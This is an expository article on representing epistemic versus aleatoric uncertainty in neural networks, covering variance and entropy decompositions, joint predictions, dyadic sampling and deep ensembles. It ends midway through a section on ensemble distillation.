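# Whether single-network predictors can represent epistemic uncertainty

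## Uncertainty about outcomes and uncertainty about the model

Researchers in uncertainty quantification, the part of statistics and machine learning that studies how far to rely on a prediction, usually distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is the uncertainty about an outcome that would remain even if you knew the true probabilities. *Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty about what those probabilities are, and more data could reduce it. The names come from the Latin *alea*, a game of dice, and the Greek *episteme*, knowledge (*It's all in your head*, 2026). *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50 percent on one occasion, but on another gives 20 percent only as a best estimate from little data.

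An ordinary neural network outputs a percentage but does not indicate how firm that percentage is. Whether one network can represent both depends on what it learns in training, and a few definitions from Bayesian statistics make the question precise.

### Theories, posteriors and the output of a classifier

A *theory* is one complete hypothesis that assigns probabilities to outcomes. For a coin, "heads comes up 70 percent of the time" is a theory. For a neural network, each setting of the weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) can play this part, since each setting assigns a probability to every label for every input. The *prior* gives each theory a probability before the data come in. To take the data into account, one multiplies each theory's prior by the probability that the theory gave to the data, then rescales the products so that they sum to one. The result is the *posterior*.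 The *predictive probability* of an outcome is the average of the probabilities that the theories assign to it, each theory weighted by its posterior:

P(y | x, D) = Σ P(θ | D) · p(y | x, θ)

Here x is the input, y is the outcome, D is the data, and the sum is over the theories θ. A posterior over theories is thus a distribution over possible outcome probabilities, known as a *second-order distribution*.

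A standard classifier contains no such distribution. It computes one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of them all. Training adjusts the weights to lower the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the observed label. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) points out that a learner trained this way captures aleatoric uncertainty but cannot express how close its estimate is to the true probability.

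Suppose someone's theories about a coin give heads an average probability of p̄, and she has to state a single probability q. By her own beliefs, her expected log loss is −p̄ log q − (1 − p̄) log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = p̄. This loss does not depend on how widely the theories are spread around p̄, so two people with the same average and very different spreads have the same best answer, and that answer does not show how their spreads differ.

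*Single network* here means one set of weights, trained once, that takes about as much compute to run as one model. The usual alternative is an *ensemble*, which is several networks trained separately on the same task. Researchers interpret disagreement among these networks as epistemic uncertainty. The compute an ensemble needs grows with the number of members, and Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) note in *Epistemic Neural Networks* that computing budgets often limit ensembles to ten members or fewer.

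### Two coins

You know that one coin is fair. You draw a second coin at random from a drawer that holds equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins, without seeing either side. For each coin, the probability of heads on the next toss is one half.

The predicted probability of heads is 0.5 for both a fair coin and a trick coin that always lands on the same, unknown side. For the fair coin there is one theory, that the probability of heads is p = 0.5, and its posterior probability is 1. For the trick coin there are two theories, p = 1 and p = 0, each with a posterior probability of 0.5, so the average of p is also 0.5.

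Now toss each coin once and suppose that both land heads. The two-tailed theory gave this result a probability of 0, so its posterior falls to 0 and the predictive probability for the trick coin jumps to 1. For the fair coin it stays at 0.5, after one toss or after a thousand. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the fair coin in the same way: no additional context or training data would let a language model improve on 50 percent. The trick coin is the opposite extreme, where a single observation settles everything. (It follows that a joint prediction of several tosses can separate the coins although a prediction of one toss cannot.)

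Osband and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts whether a random person would label a drawing "rabbit" or "duck", and outputs 0.5 for each. The same output could mean that people are split over the drawing, or that nearly everyone sees a duck and the network needs more training data to predict this.

The difference between uncertainty about the outcome and uncertainty about the model does not matter to someone who must bet on the next toss immediately, because a fair price for the bet depends only on the probability of 0.5. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede this for an agent that must decide. The difference matters when the agent can turn the coin over first, ask somebody, or refuse the bet.

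*Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) describes many systems in safety-critical use as prone to overconfident predictions on inputs unlike their training data, where a pause or a human check would be most useful. Systems that reject actions by their estimated probability of harm have a further problem, because a cautious bound on the risk depends on what each theory implies, and this can't be recovered from the average over theories.

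### Two ways to split the total

Given the second-order distribution, two standard formulas divide the total uncertainty about the next outcome into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. The probability of heads under a theory is p, its posterior average is p̄, and E denotes averaging over the posterior. Heads count as 1 and tails as 0.

The first formula is the law of total variance: total variance equals expected variance plus variance of the mean. For a coin this reads

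p̄(1 − p̄) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

and the proof takes one line. The expected variance is p̄ − E[p²], the variance of p is E[p²] − p̄², and E[p²] drops out of the sum. The expected variance is the randomness that each theory leaves in the toss. Var(p) is the disagreement among the theories about the probability of heads.

The second formula uses entropy, h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which measures uncertainty in bits and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. The entropy of the average equals the average entropy plus a remainder:

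h(p̄) = E[h(p)] + I

The remainder I is the *mutual information* between the outcome and the theory, which is the average number of bits by which learning the true theory would reduce uncertainty about the outcome. The table shows the results of both formulas for the two coins and for a third coin we know nothing about, so every p between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

| | Fair coin | Two-headed or two-tailed | Unknown bias |
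|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive probability of heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expected variance (aleatoric) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Variance of the mean (epistemic) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| Entropy of the average, in bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average entropy (aleatoric) | 1 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Mutual information (epistemic) | 0 | 1 | 0.28 |

Both formulas completely separate the fair coin from the trick coin, even though the two coins have the same total uncertainty. They differ a little on the third coin, where ignorance makes up a third of the total under the variance formula and 28 percent under the entropy formula. The gap can be much wider for outcomes on a continuous scale. If one theory puts the outcome close to 0 and another puts it at +1 or −1 with equal probability, both have a mean of 0. The variance of the mean is then 0 and does not reflect the disagreement.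 Mutual information does reflect it, which is why *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) adds the entropy formula to the variance formula.

Either formula applies to an ensemble if a plain average over its members replaces the posterior average. Both also apply to a single network, but it represents only one hypothesis, so the variance and the mutual information are 0 for every input. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) makes the general point that an agent with only one probability distribution acts as though it knew that distribution precisely, so its epistemic uncertainty is 0. Any method that gets a positive number from one network must therefore introduce the missing spread some other way.

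### The dispute over the measures

The two identities are theorems, but critics dispute whether their terms measure what they are named for. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) lists properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have and shows that mutual information lacks several of them.

One requirement is that epistemic uncertainty should be greatest under complete ignorance, which they represent with the third coin. But the third coin scores 0.28 bits and the trick coin 1 bit, even though someone holding the trick coin knows that it always lands the same way. Another requirement is that the measure should not change when the distribution over p shifts without changing shape. Yet a belief spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 scores 0.039 bits, and one spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85 scores 0.043.

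How serious the first complaint is depends on what one wants to measure. If epistemic uncertainty is the part of the uncertainty about the next toss that knowing p would remove, the trick coin should score higher, because knowing p settles its toss but mostly does not settle the third coin's. Wimmer and colleagues agree that the numbers are correct and meaningful in this sense, but they conclude that mutual information measures conflict among theories, not ignorance.

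Their objection to adding aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to get the total is harder to dismiss. They argue that ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum before any data arrive. If the two share a scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves 0 for the aleatoric part, even though the coin may well be fair. They conclude that the difference is at best a lower bound on the true randomness. The average entropy has a related defect, because it is a guess that depends on what the learner knows. For the third coin it is 0.72 bits, although the learner can infer only that the true value is between 0 and 1.

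Their experiments support this. They trained ensembles of ten networks, and also single networks with an approximate posterior around the trained weights, on increasing shares of two image datasets, from 1 percent to 100 percent. In three of the four combinations of method and dataset, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the data grew, even though aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be irreducible.

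Sale and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, responded with measures based on variance. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts these measures on the grounds that they avoid the violations. They do avoid the one involving the sideways shift, which leaves variance unchanged, but not the one involving complete ignorance, since the variance of p in the table is 0.083 for the third coin and 0.25 for the trick coin.

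### The dispute over the division itself

A more radical criticism is that two concepts are too few. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) identifies at least four quantities that are called "aleatoric": the entropy that would remain in the model's prediction after infinite data, the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the evaluation data, and the average entropy over the current theories. These quantities generally differ, though they can be equal in special cases.

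One proposal defines uncertainty in terms of a decision and its loss, as the lowest loss one can expect given one's beliefs. This is variance for squared loss and entropy for log loss. Splitting this uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts also requires a learning method and a policy for gathering data. On this view, mutual information only estimates how far infinite data would reduce the entropy of the prediction, by simulating future data from the model's present beliefs. In toy problems, this estimate was poor when observations were few, even with exact Bayesian updating. Mutual information nevertheless works well for choosing which examples to label next, and a suggested explanation is that it tracks what the next observation would reveal about the parameters.

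*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that whether more data reduce uncertainty can depend on where the data are gathered. Suppose there are two places, and a hidden fair bit determines every label at the second. Labels at the first place are coin flips unrelated to the bit, and all training data come from there. A Bayesian asked about a label at the second place has one bit of uncertainty. All of it is mutual information, so it is all epistemic by the standard measure. But the standard definition says epistemic uncertainty is what more training data remove, and by that definition none of it is epistemic, because no amount of further data from the first place reduces it. One label from the second place would remove it entirely.

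Young therefore divides uncertainty into three types: aleatoric, reducible by more data of the same kind, and reducible only by data from elsewhere. According to Young, the defence that "reducible" always meant reducible in principle, by some data or other, concedes the point, because reducibility then depends on which data one allows. Young adds that working systems rely on the narrow meaning whenever they respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same data. The example is extreme, but the problem persists in milder cases. If a small fraction of the training data comes from the second place, the uncertainty eventually declines, but a sample of n points barely reduces it unless that fraction is at least about 1/n.

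The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the model and its inputs. *JUCAL* (2026) observes that measuring additional features of the input can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a richer model can resolve what a simpler one treats as noise. A fair coin toss, for example, is irreducibly random only to someone who cannot measure the spin and speed of the throw.

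Defenders of the division accept this relativity but deny that it is a problem. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, argue that the measures need no axioms, because they follow from the choice of loss. They draw a theory at random, draw an outcome from it, and use the loss to score the true distribution on that outcome. The average score splits into the gap between the average prediction and the truth, the disagreement among the theories, and the randomness within each theory. Under log loss the last two are mutual information and average entropy, and under squared loss they are the two variance terms. On this view, the two formulas measure different things, and an axiom that one of them violates is a requirement on the loss.

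This resolves much of the dispute over axioms. The first of the three terms is still a problem because nobody can compute it without knowing the truth. If all the theories agree but are wrong, they show no epistemic uncertainty. Practice has changed little. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still presents the entropy split as the standard tool for choosing training examples, abstaining on doubtful inputs and detecting inputs unlike the training data. But *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) cites several recent studies in which the measures did not consistently isolate the sources of uncertainty they were meant to capture, and others in which the epistemic term shrank as networks grew, even though the data remained just as limited.

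*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) defends the estimates more constructively, by giving a sufficient condition for them to be right. The condition concerns all the inputs that a predictor treats alike, such as all the coins from the magician's drawer. The predictor's second-order distribution must match the way the true probabilities vary across that group, which for these coins means half are 0 and half are 1. The aleatoric estimate then equals the average true randomness in the group, which is zero for the coins. The epistemic estimate describes real variation among the coins, which anyone can check by tossing enough of them more than once.

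## Why joint predictions reveal what single predictions hide

A *marginal prediction* is a prediction of one label for one input. A *joint prediction* is one probability distribution over several labels together, which can express that the labels depend on a shared unknown. Osband and colleagues return to the rabbit-or-duck drawing to show the difference. Two random people label the same drawing, and a network must give a probability to each of the four possible pairs of labels. If people are evenly split over the drawing, the labels are independent:

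| Independent table | Second label: rabbit | Second label: duck |
|---|---|---|
| First label: rabbit | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First label: duck | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If everyone sees the same animal but the network has not yet learned which, the labels must agree:

| Diagonal table | Second label: rabbit | Second label: duck |
|---|---|---|
| First label: rabbit | 0.5 | 0 |
| First label: duck | 0 | 0.5 |

Every row and column in both tables sums to 0.5, so the marginal predictions are identical. But once the first person answers "rabbit", the predictions for the second person differ. By Bayes' rule, the new probability that the second person also answers "rabbit" is the probability that both do divided by the probability that the first does. In the independent table this is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so the first answer doesn't change the prediction for the second. In the diagonal table it is 0.5/0.5 = 1. A joint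 prediction therefore specifies how the prediction would change with more data.

The link to the variance formula is exact. Under a theory that gives "rabbit" the probability p, two people both answer "rabbit" with probability p². Averaging over the theories gives

P(rabbit, rabbit) = E[p²] = p̄² + Var(p)

so the excess of this cell over p̄² is the epistemic variance. It is 0 in the independent table and 0.25 in the diagonal one. Two labels reveal no more than the variance, but three reveal E[p³], and so on. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, note that under certain technical conditions the error of the joint prediction converges, as the number of labels grows, to the error of the posterior over theories.

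An ordinary network's only joint prediction is the product of its marginal predictions, which makes the labels independent, so it cannot produce the diagonal table from marginal predictions of 0.5. An ensemble's joint prediction is found by taking this product for each member and then averaging over the members. An ensemble of two networks, one nearly certain of "rabbit" and the other of "duck", gives almost exactly the diagonal table.

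### Joint log loss

*Joint log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the joint prediction gave to the labels that people actually chose:

−ln P̂(y₁, …, y_τ)

Here τ is the number of labels, and τ = 1 gives the usual marginal log loss. The table below shows the loss for two labels in nats (natural-log units). The last row is for a predictor that treats every proportion of rabbit-seers as equally likely, like the coin of unknown bias, so it assigns probability 1/3 to each agreeing pair and 1/6 to each differing pair.

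| | Labels agree | Labels differ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent table | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Diagonal table | 0.69 | infinite |
| Unknown proportion | 1.10 | 1.79 |

The marginal log loss is 0.69 per label in all of these cases. If everyone sees the same animal, the diagonal table has the lowest joint log loss. If people are evenly split, half of all pairs differ and the diagonal table's expected joint loss is infinite. The predictor in the last row then averages 1.45, only slightly worse than the ideal 1.39.

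Joint log loss for two labels is the loss on the first label plus the loss on the second after the prediction has taken the first into account. Marginal log loss omits the second term, which measures whether the first label moves the prediction by the right amount. Someone with several theories about the drawing minimizes her expected joint log loss by reporting the joint distribution that those theories imply. Joint log loss therefore gives her a reason to reveal the spread of her theories, which marginal log loss does not. Osband and colleagues use joint log loss only to evaluate networks after training; training on pairs of labels is a separate method.

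### What good decisions require

Osband and colleagues prove two results about decisions. The first is that even perfect marginal predictions can lead to decisions no better than random guesses. The reward used in their proof is easiest to see with two labels. Before two people label the drawing, you guess both answers, and you win if exactly one guess is right. Suppose everyone sees the same animal, but you don't know which. Guessing "rabbit" for one person and "duck" for the other always wins. A predictor with the independent table gives every pair of guesses a 50 percent chance of winning, so its predictions provide no basis for choosing among them. Choosing a pair at random wins half the time.

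For any even number τ of labels, the proof codes "rabbit" as 1 and "duck" as −1 and sets the reward for guesses a₁, …, a_τ at

1 − ((a₁y₁ + … + a_τy_τ)/τ)²

Guessing "rabbit" for half the labels and "duck" for the other half earns the full reward of 1 when all the labels agree. Under independent labels, every set of guesses has the same expected reward, 1 − 1/τ. Random guessing actually earns this amount on average, so it falls short of the full reward by 1/τ, which is 0.5 for two labels but only 0.1 for ten. The theorem shows that marginal accuracy guarantees nothing better than guessing, but it does not show how often real decisions have this structure.

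The other result limits how much expected reward is lost by using the network's joint prediction to choose an action. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the action and the τ labels. Let P be the joint prediction of an exact Bayesian and P̂ the network's. The *KL divergence* from P to P̂ is the expected joint log loss of P̂ minus that of P. The expected reward of the action that looks best under P̂ is within √(2 · KL) of the best possible.

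To see why, let R(a) be the expected reward of action a under P, and R̂(a) the same under P̂. Let a* be the truly best action, â the chosen one, and δ half the sum of the absolute differences between P and P̂. Then

R(a*) ≤ R̂(a*) + δ ≤ R̂(â) + δ ≤ R(â) + 2δ

The outer steps hold because switching between P and P̂ cannot change the expectation of a reward between 0 and 1 by more than δ. The middle step holds because â is the best action under P̂. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, states that 2δ is at most √(2 · KL), which completes the argument. Jensen's inequality extends it to an average over inputs. (The proof that Wen and colleagues print omits the last comparison, between R̂(â) and R(â), but their bound is correct.)

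The guarantee covers every reward function in this range, but it is loose. An excess loss of 0.005 nats limits the shortfall to 0.1, while an excess of half a nat or more gives no information, because the limit is then at least 1. The guarantee is also hard to apply to real data, because nobody knows the exact Bayesian's loss. Test labels give an estimate of a network's joint log loss, which is enough to rank networks but not to tell how close the best one is to optimal.

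Wen and colleagues give a less contrived example, in which a service must recommend two of four films to a customer who belongs to one of two equally likely types. One type is almost certain to enjoy film 1 and dislike film 2, and the other type has the opposite tastes. Films 3 and 4 appeal moderately to both types. Averaged over the two types, the chance of enjoyment is 50 percent for films 1 and 2 and 62 percent for films 3 and 4. A service that relies on marginal predictions would therefore recommend films 3 and 4, and more than 10 percent of customers would enjoy neither. Recommending films 1 and 2 almost guarantees that the customer enjoys one of them.

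The difference matters more when decisions produce data. Suppose that all but one of K slot machines pay out half the time, and the remaining machine pays out either always or never, with equal probability. It makes sense to try that machine first, but its marginal prediction is the same as the others', so an agent with only marginal predictions needs on the order of K plays to find the best policy. Wen and colleagues also prove that accurate joint predictions are enough for near-optimal play in problems of this kind, though their bound requires an error much smaller than 1/K.

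An agent that learns from a stream of data without storing the data needs joint information, even if it only makes marginal predictions. Wen and colleagues show that to come within ε nats of the ideal cumulative loss, such an agent must retain all but ε nats of the information that past data provide about the joint distribution of future labels.

### The Neural Testbed

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) tests joint predictions on artificial classification problems generated by random neural networks. Each generating network has two hidden layers of 50 units, takes two numbers as input and gives probabilities for two classes. A temperature setting controls how noisy the labels are. The method under test trains on between 1 and 1,000 labelled examples and then predicts either one label or ten labels jointly. Since the experimenters know the generating network, they can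 compute the true probabilities and score a method by how much its log loss exceeds theirs. They can also draw unlimited new test data, which prevents researchers from tuning their methods to one fixed dataset.

Across seven methods, scores for predicting single labels ranged from 0.122 to 0.130, while scores for predicting ten labels jointly ranged from 0.947 to 1.375 (lower is better). On the joint test, a single network scored 1.367 and an ordinary ensemble scored 1.356, so the disagreement among the ensemble's members barely helped. The best joint score came from a method that samples many settings of the weights from an approximate posterior, which takes orders of magnitude more computation.

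Osband and colleagues then tested whether these scores predict how well agents make decisions. At each of 50,000 steps, an agent chose among 1,000 actions, each described by 50 numbers. It drew one theory from its approximate posterior and took the action that was best under that theory. Total reward was strongly correlated with the quality of joint predictions but not significantly correlated with that of marginal predictions. This is good evidence that joint predictions matter for agents that explore, though the procedure depends directly on variation among theories and so favours methods that represent it well.

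The generating networks resemble the networks under test, which could favor some methods. But when the experimenters changed the generating networks' width and activation function, the ranking of methods by joint score stayed much the same, while the ranking by marginal score sometimes reversed. *The Neural Testbed* presents the benchmark as a sanity check, where failure is more informative than success. *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) uses it the same way and describes its tasks as small-scale and artificial.

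### Why the test inputs must repeat

Wen and colleagues cite earlier work by Wang, Sun and Grosse, who reported that joint scores add little to marginal ones in practice. The choice of test inputs may explain much of the disagreement with studies that found joint scores informative.

*Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) describes a bag of coins, each with its own unknown bias. One predictor treats all tosses as independent and fair, so it never learns from a result. Its marginal predictions are perfect, and its joint predictions are wrong only when the same coin is tossed more than once in a test batch. With 1,000 coins and batches of ten tosses, that happens in about 4 percent of batches. In the rest, the predictor does as well as an exact Bayesian.

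Inputs with many dimensions create the same problem. Two random points in a high-dimensional space usually have little in common, so knowing the label of one barely helps predict the label of the other. Osband and colleagues demonstrate this with logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. With five or more input dimensions, even batches of 10,000 labels did not produce a twofold difference in score between the optimal predictor and one that always answers 0.5. Using larger batches doesn't solve the problem, because the computation soon becomes impractical.

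Their remedy is *dyadic sampling*. For each batch, they draw two inputs at random, then fill the batch by picking one of the two with equal probability ten times. Most batches then contain several copies of each input, and the copies' labels depend on a shared unknown. Batches of ten were then enough to distinguish the predictors, even in high dimensions.

Testing on copies of a single input would not be enough. A predictor could treat all the coins in the bag as one coin of unknown bias and still score perfectly on any batch drawn from one coin, even though it could never learn that one coin is better than another. Testing on two different inputs reveals this mistake. Osband and colleagues call the method a heuristic and concede that a predictor can be designed to do well on pairs of inputs but badly on larger sets.

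Dyadic sampling has since spread beyond artificial problems. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) uses it to evaluate joint predictions of people's preferences. But when an image dataset records only one label per image, every copy of an image in a batch carries the same label. The copies agree even if people would disagree about the image, so the test cannot penalize a predictor that mistakes ambiguity for ignorance. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that a "cheating" predictor could exploit the repetition, so they also tested randomly cropped and flipped copies, with similar results. Cropping and flipping make the repetition harder to detect, but the copies still share one label. Only several independent labels for the same image would remove the problem.

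### Rare inputs

Joint log loss is an average over a test distribution, and dyadic sampling draws its pairs from that same distribution. Suppose a network is optimal except on one batch in 10,000, which contains an unfamiliar kind of input and has a joint log loss 5 nats above the optimum. The average excess is then 0.0005 nats. By the guarantee above, decisions fall short by at most about 0.03 on average, but the guarantee gives no useful limit for the unfamiliar inputs alone. A good average score therefore offers little reassurance if actions on those inputs could do serious harm.

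Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence of this gap in *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*. They tested an image classifier with an epinet, a small added network that greatly improves joint log loss. On photographs chosen to fool a standard classifier, the model with the epinet had much better joint log loss than ensembles of up to 30 networks, but it classified fewer than 10 percent of the images correctly. It also did little better than chance at picking out photographs of things that belonged to none of the training classes.

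In the experiment behind the second failure, Lu and colleagues flagged an image as unfamiliar when its highest class probability was low. That probability is a marginal quantity, so the experiment does not settle whether variation among the epinet's predictions would have identified the unfamiliar images. They suggest that the network needs a stronger prior, one that allows for inputs unlike its training data.

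## Disagreement among separately trained networks

A single network provides no spread of predictions across models, so researchers judge single-network methods against ensembles, whose members can disagree. This comparison depends on the quality of the ensemble, and its members sometimes agree or disagree for reasons unrelated to how well the data determine the answer.

### Training a deep ensemble

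Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell set out the standard recipe, known as a *deep ensemble*, in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). Take M networks of the same design and give each one different random starting weights. Train each separately on the whole dataset, shuffled differently, with a loss such as log loss that rewards honest probabilities. For a new input, average the M predictions:

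p̄(y | x) = (1/M) Σ pₘ(y | x)

"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation Using Deep Ensembles" recommends an ensemble of five networks (M = 5). Optionally, each network also trains on copies of its inputs shifted slightly in a direction that raises its loss, which smooths the predictions around each example.

When the outcome is a number, each network outputs a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ². By the law of total variance, the variance of the combined prediction is the average of the σₘ² plus the variance of the μₘ. A common shortcut is to use only the variance of the μₘ. On a toy problem with 20 noisy points along a cubic curve, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this shortcut worked less well than also learning the variances, and that combining networks helped most far from the training points.

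An ensemble gives each of its M members a weight of 1/M, so it does not perform Bayesian updating, which would shift weight towards the theories that best predicted the data. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) summarizes the case for treating the members as approximate draws from a posterior anyway: random starts and noisy training lead to different solutions, and the usual penalty on large network weights acts as an implicit prior. But nobody chose that prior for this purpose, so training this way does not guarantee that the members differ by the right amount.

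### Three members and three drawings

Suppose three networks have learned to predict whether a random person will label a drawing "rabbit" or "duck", and each is given the same three drawings. The first is ambiguous and resembles many training examples, the second is in an unfamiliar style, and the third shows a cat, an animal that appears in none of the networks' training data. The table gives each network's probability of "rabbit" and the results of the variance and entropy formulas.

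| | Ambiguous | Unfamiliar style | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.97 |
| Member 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Member 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| Entropy of the average, in bits | 1 | 1 | 0.194 |
| Average entropy (aleatoric) | 1 | 0.646 | 0.193 |
| Mutual information (epistemic) | 0 | 0.354 | 0.002 |
| Variance of the mean (epistemic) | 0 | 0.107 | 0.0001 |

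The networks' average prediction is the same for the first two drawings, but the amount of disagreement differs. For the cat, the networks give a confident answer with almost no measured epistemic uncertainty, although they have learned nothing about cats.

Small ensembles also understate the variance of the distribution their members are drawn from. If the draws are independent, the variance computed from M members is on average (M − 1)/M of the true variance, which is two thirds for three members and 90 percent for ten.

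### What resampling the data adds

*Bootstrapping* gives each member its own dataset, made by drawing N examples with replacement from the original N. The chance that a given example is never drawn is (1 − 1/N)^N, which approaches 1/e, or about 37 percent, as N grows. Each member therefore trains on about 63 percent of the distinct examples, and the members' disagreement reflects how much the prediction depends on which examples were in the dataset.

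For some models, training each ensemble member on a different resample of the data (bootstrapping) is the only source of variation. If the loss has a single lowest point, as in logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, every random start ends at the same weights, so members trained on the same data agree everywhere, however little data there is. Neural networks have many low points, so random starts alone produce different members. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made their ensembles worse and that random starts with shuffling were sufficient. But they evaluated the averaged prediction, and a score for that average does not measure whether the members disagree by the right amount.

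Resampling can also understate uncertainty when there is little data. If a coin lands heads on all three of three tosses, every resampled dataset contains only heads. Ensemble members that each estimate the probability of heads from the frequency in their dataset will therefore all give 1. A Bayesian who started with a uniform prior over the coin's bias would have a posterior mean of 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.16.

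### Why members can agree where there are no data

Training compares a network's outputs with labels only at the training inputs. On other inputs, the outputs depend on the network's design and training procedure, which the ensemble members share. If every rabbit in the training photographs sits on grass and every duck on water, all the members may learn to rely on the background and classify a duck on grass as a rabbit. Resampling doesn't help, because every subset of the photographs has the same pattern. The loss contains no term that penalizes this agreement. One remedy is to give each member a different prior function, a fixed random network whose output is added to the member's own.

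### Disagreement shrinks as networks grow

Kirsch starts from the fact that averaging predictions reduces the disagreement between them. If four members predict 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, their mutual information is 0.53 bits. Averaging each 0.9 with a 0.1 gives two models that both predict 0.5. The disagreement between these models is 0, and all 0.53 bits are within the pairs. More generally, the variance between averages of M independent members is 1/M of the variance between individual members. An ensemble made up of large ensembles therefore shows almost no disagreement between them, whatever the input.

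To demonstrate this, Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into groups of increasing size. The disagreement between groups on photographs of house numbers, which the classifiers had never seen, shrank as the groups grew. So did its usefulness for picking out those photographs, though only modestly. (Part of the shrinkage comes from having fewer groups to compare, since 24 networks make only two groups of twelve.)

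The conjecture is that a wide network does something similar internally. Each layer sums over many units, which may average away differences that would otherwise reach the output. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and then tested versions with hidden layers up to 128 times wider. Accuracy stayed about the same and disagreement fell, including on pictures of clothing. The table gives the average gap in mutual information between clothing and digits, and the *AUROC*, which is the probability that a random clothing picture scores higher than a random digit (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

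| Width | Gap in mutual information | AUROC, mutual information | AUROC, entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.188 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| ×8 | 0.144 | 0.842 | 0.847 |
| ×128 | 0.100 | 0.848 | 0.851 |

Ensembles of wider networks still ranked the inputs well, slightly better than ensembles of narrow networks. But the gap almost halved, so a threshold tuned on narrow networks could miss unfamiliar inputs on wide ones. The ranking may not always hold up as width increases. Kirsch cites Fellaji and Pennerath, who found that detection deteriorated significantly with width for similar networks trained on CIFAR-10.

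The cause remains open. Kirsch points to the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which he says every random start leads to the same predictor, but calls the link speculative. Under squared loss, however, the theory allows members to differ away from the training data unless their outputs start at zero. Each member's output after training is its initial output plus a correction that removes its errors on the training data. The correction follows the same rule for every start, but the initial outputs are random.

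Kirsch also tried to recover the missing disagreement from one wide network. He trained ten masks, each keeping only some of the network's weights, to fit the training data while differing from one another. The ten subnetworks disagreed almost as much as a real ensemble of the same width. The procedure rewards the masks for being different, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. Kirsch says the result fits the conjecture but doesn't prove it.

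A second version needs no extra training. Many image classifiers average their features over regions of the image before choosing a class, and skipping this step gives separate class scores for each region. Kirsch used up to 49 regions for ResNet-family classifiers and up to 256 for MaxViT. For the ResNet classifiers, disagreement among the regions was generally better than the original network's entropy at ranking images by how well the network would classify them, but calibration was worse. Because the regions show different parts of the image, some of their disagreement reflects the object's location rather than epistemic uncertainty.

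### Whether one larger network would do

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) argues that a single larger network gives similar benefits. Kirsch's results partly support this for detecting unfamiliar inputs. At every width, the entropy of the average prediction separated clothing from digits slightly better than mutual information did, and the entropy of one wide network did better than that of the ten subnetworks extracted from it.

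The main reply is that detection is only one use of uncertainty. If a larger network outputs 0.5 for both the ambiguous drawing and the one in an unfamiliar style, its output still doesn't distinguish them. In practice, though, plain ensembles gain little from their advantage. On the Neural Testbed, their joint predictions were barely better than a single network's, perhaps because random starts don't produce the right kind of disagreement.

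### Distilling an ensemble into one network

*Distillation* avoids running every member of an ensemble by training one network, the student, to reproduce their predictions. A student trained only on the average prediction loses information about how much the members disagree. Ensemble distribution distillation (EnD²), introduced by Malinin and colleagues, instead trains the student to output a second-order distribution.

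For C classes, the student outputs C positive numbers α(x), which specify a *Dirichlet distribution* over the class probabilities. The student's loss is

−Σᵢ Σⱼ log Dir(pⱼ(xᵢ); α(xᵢ))

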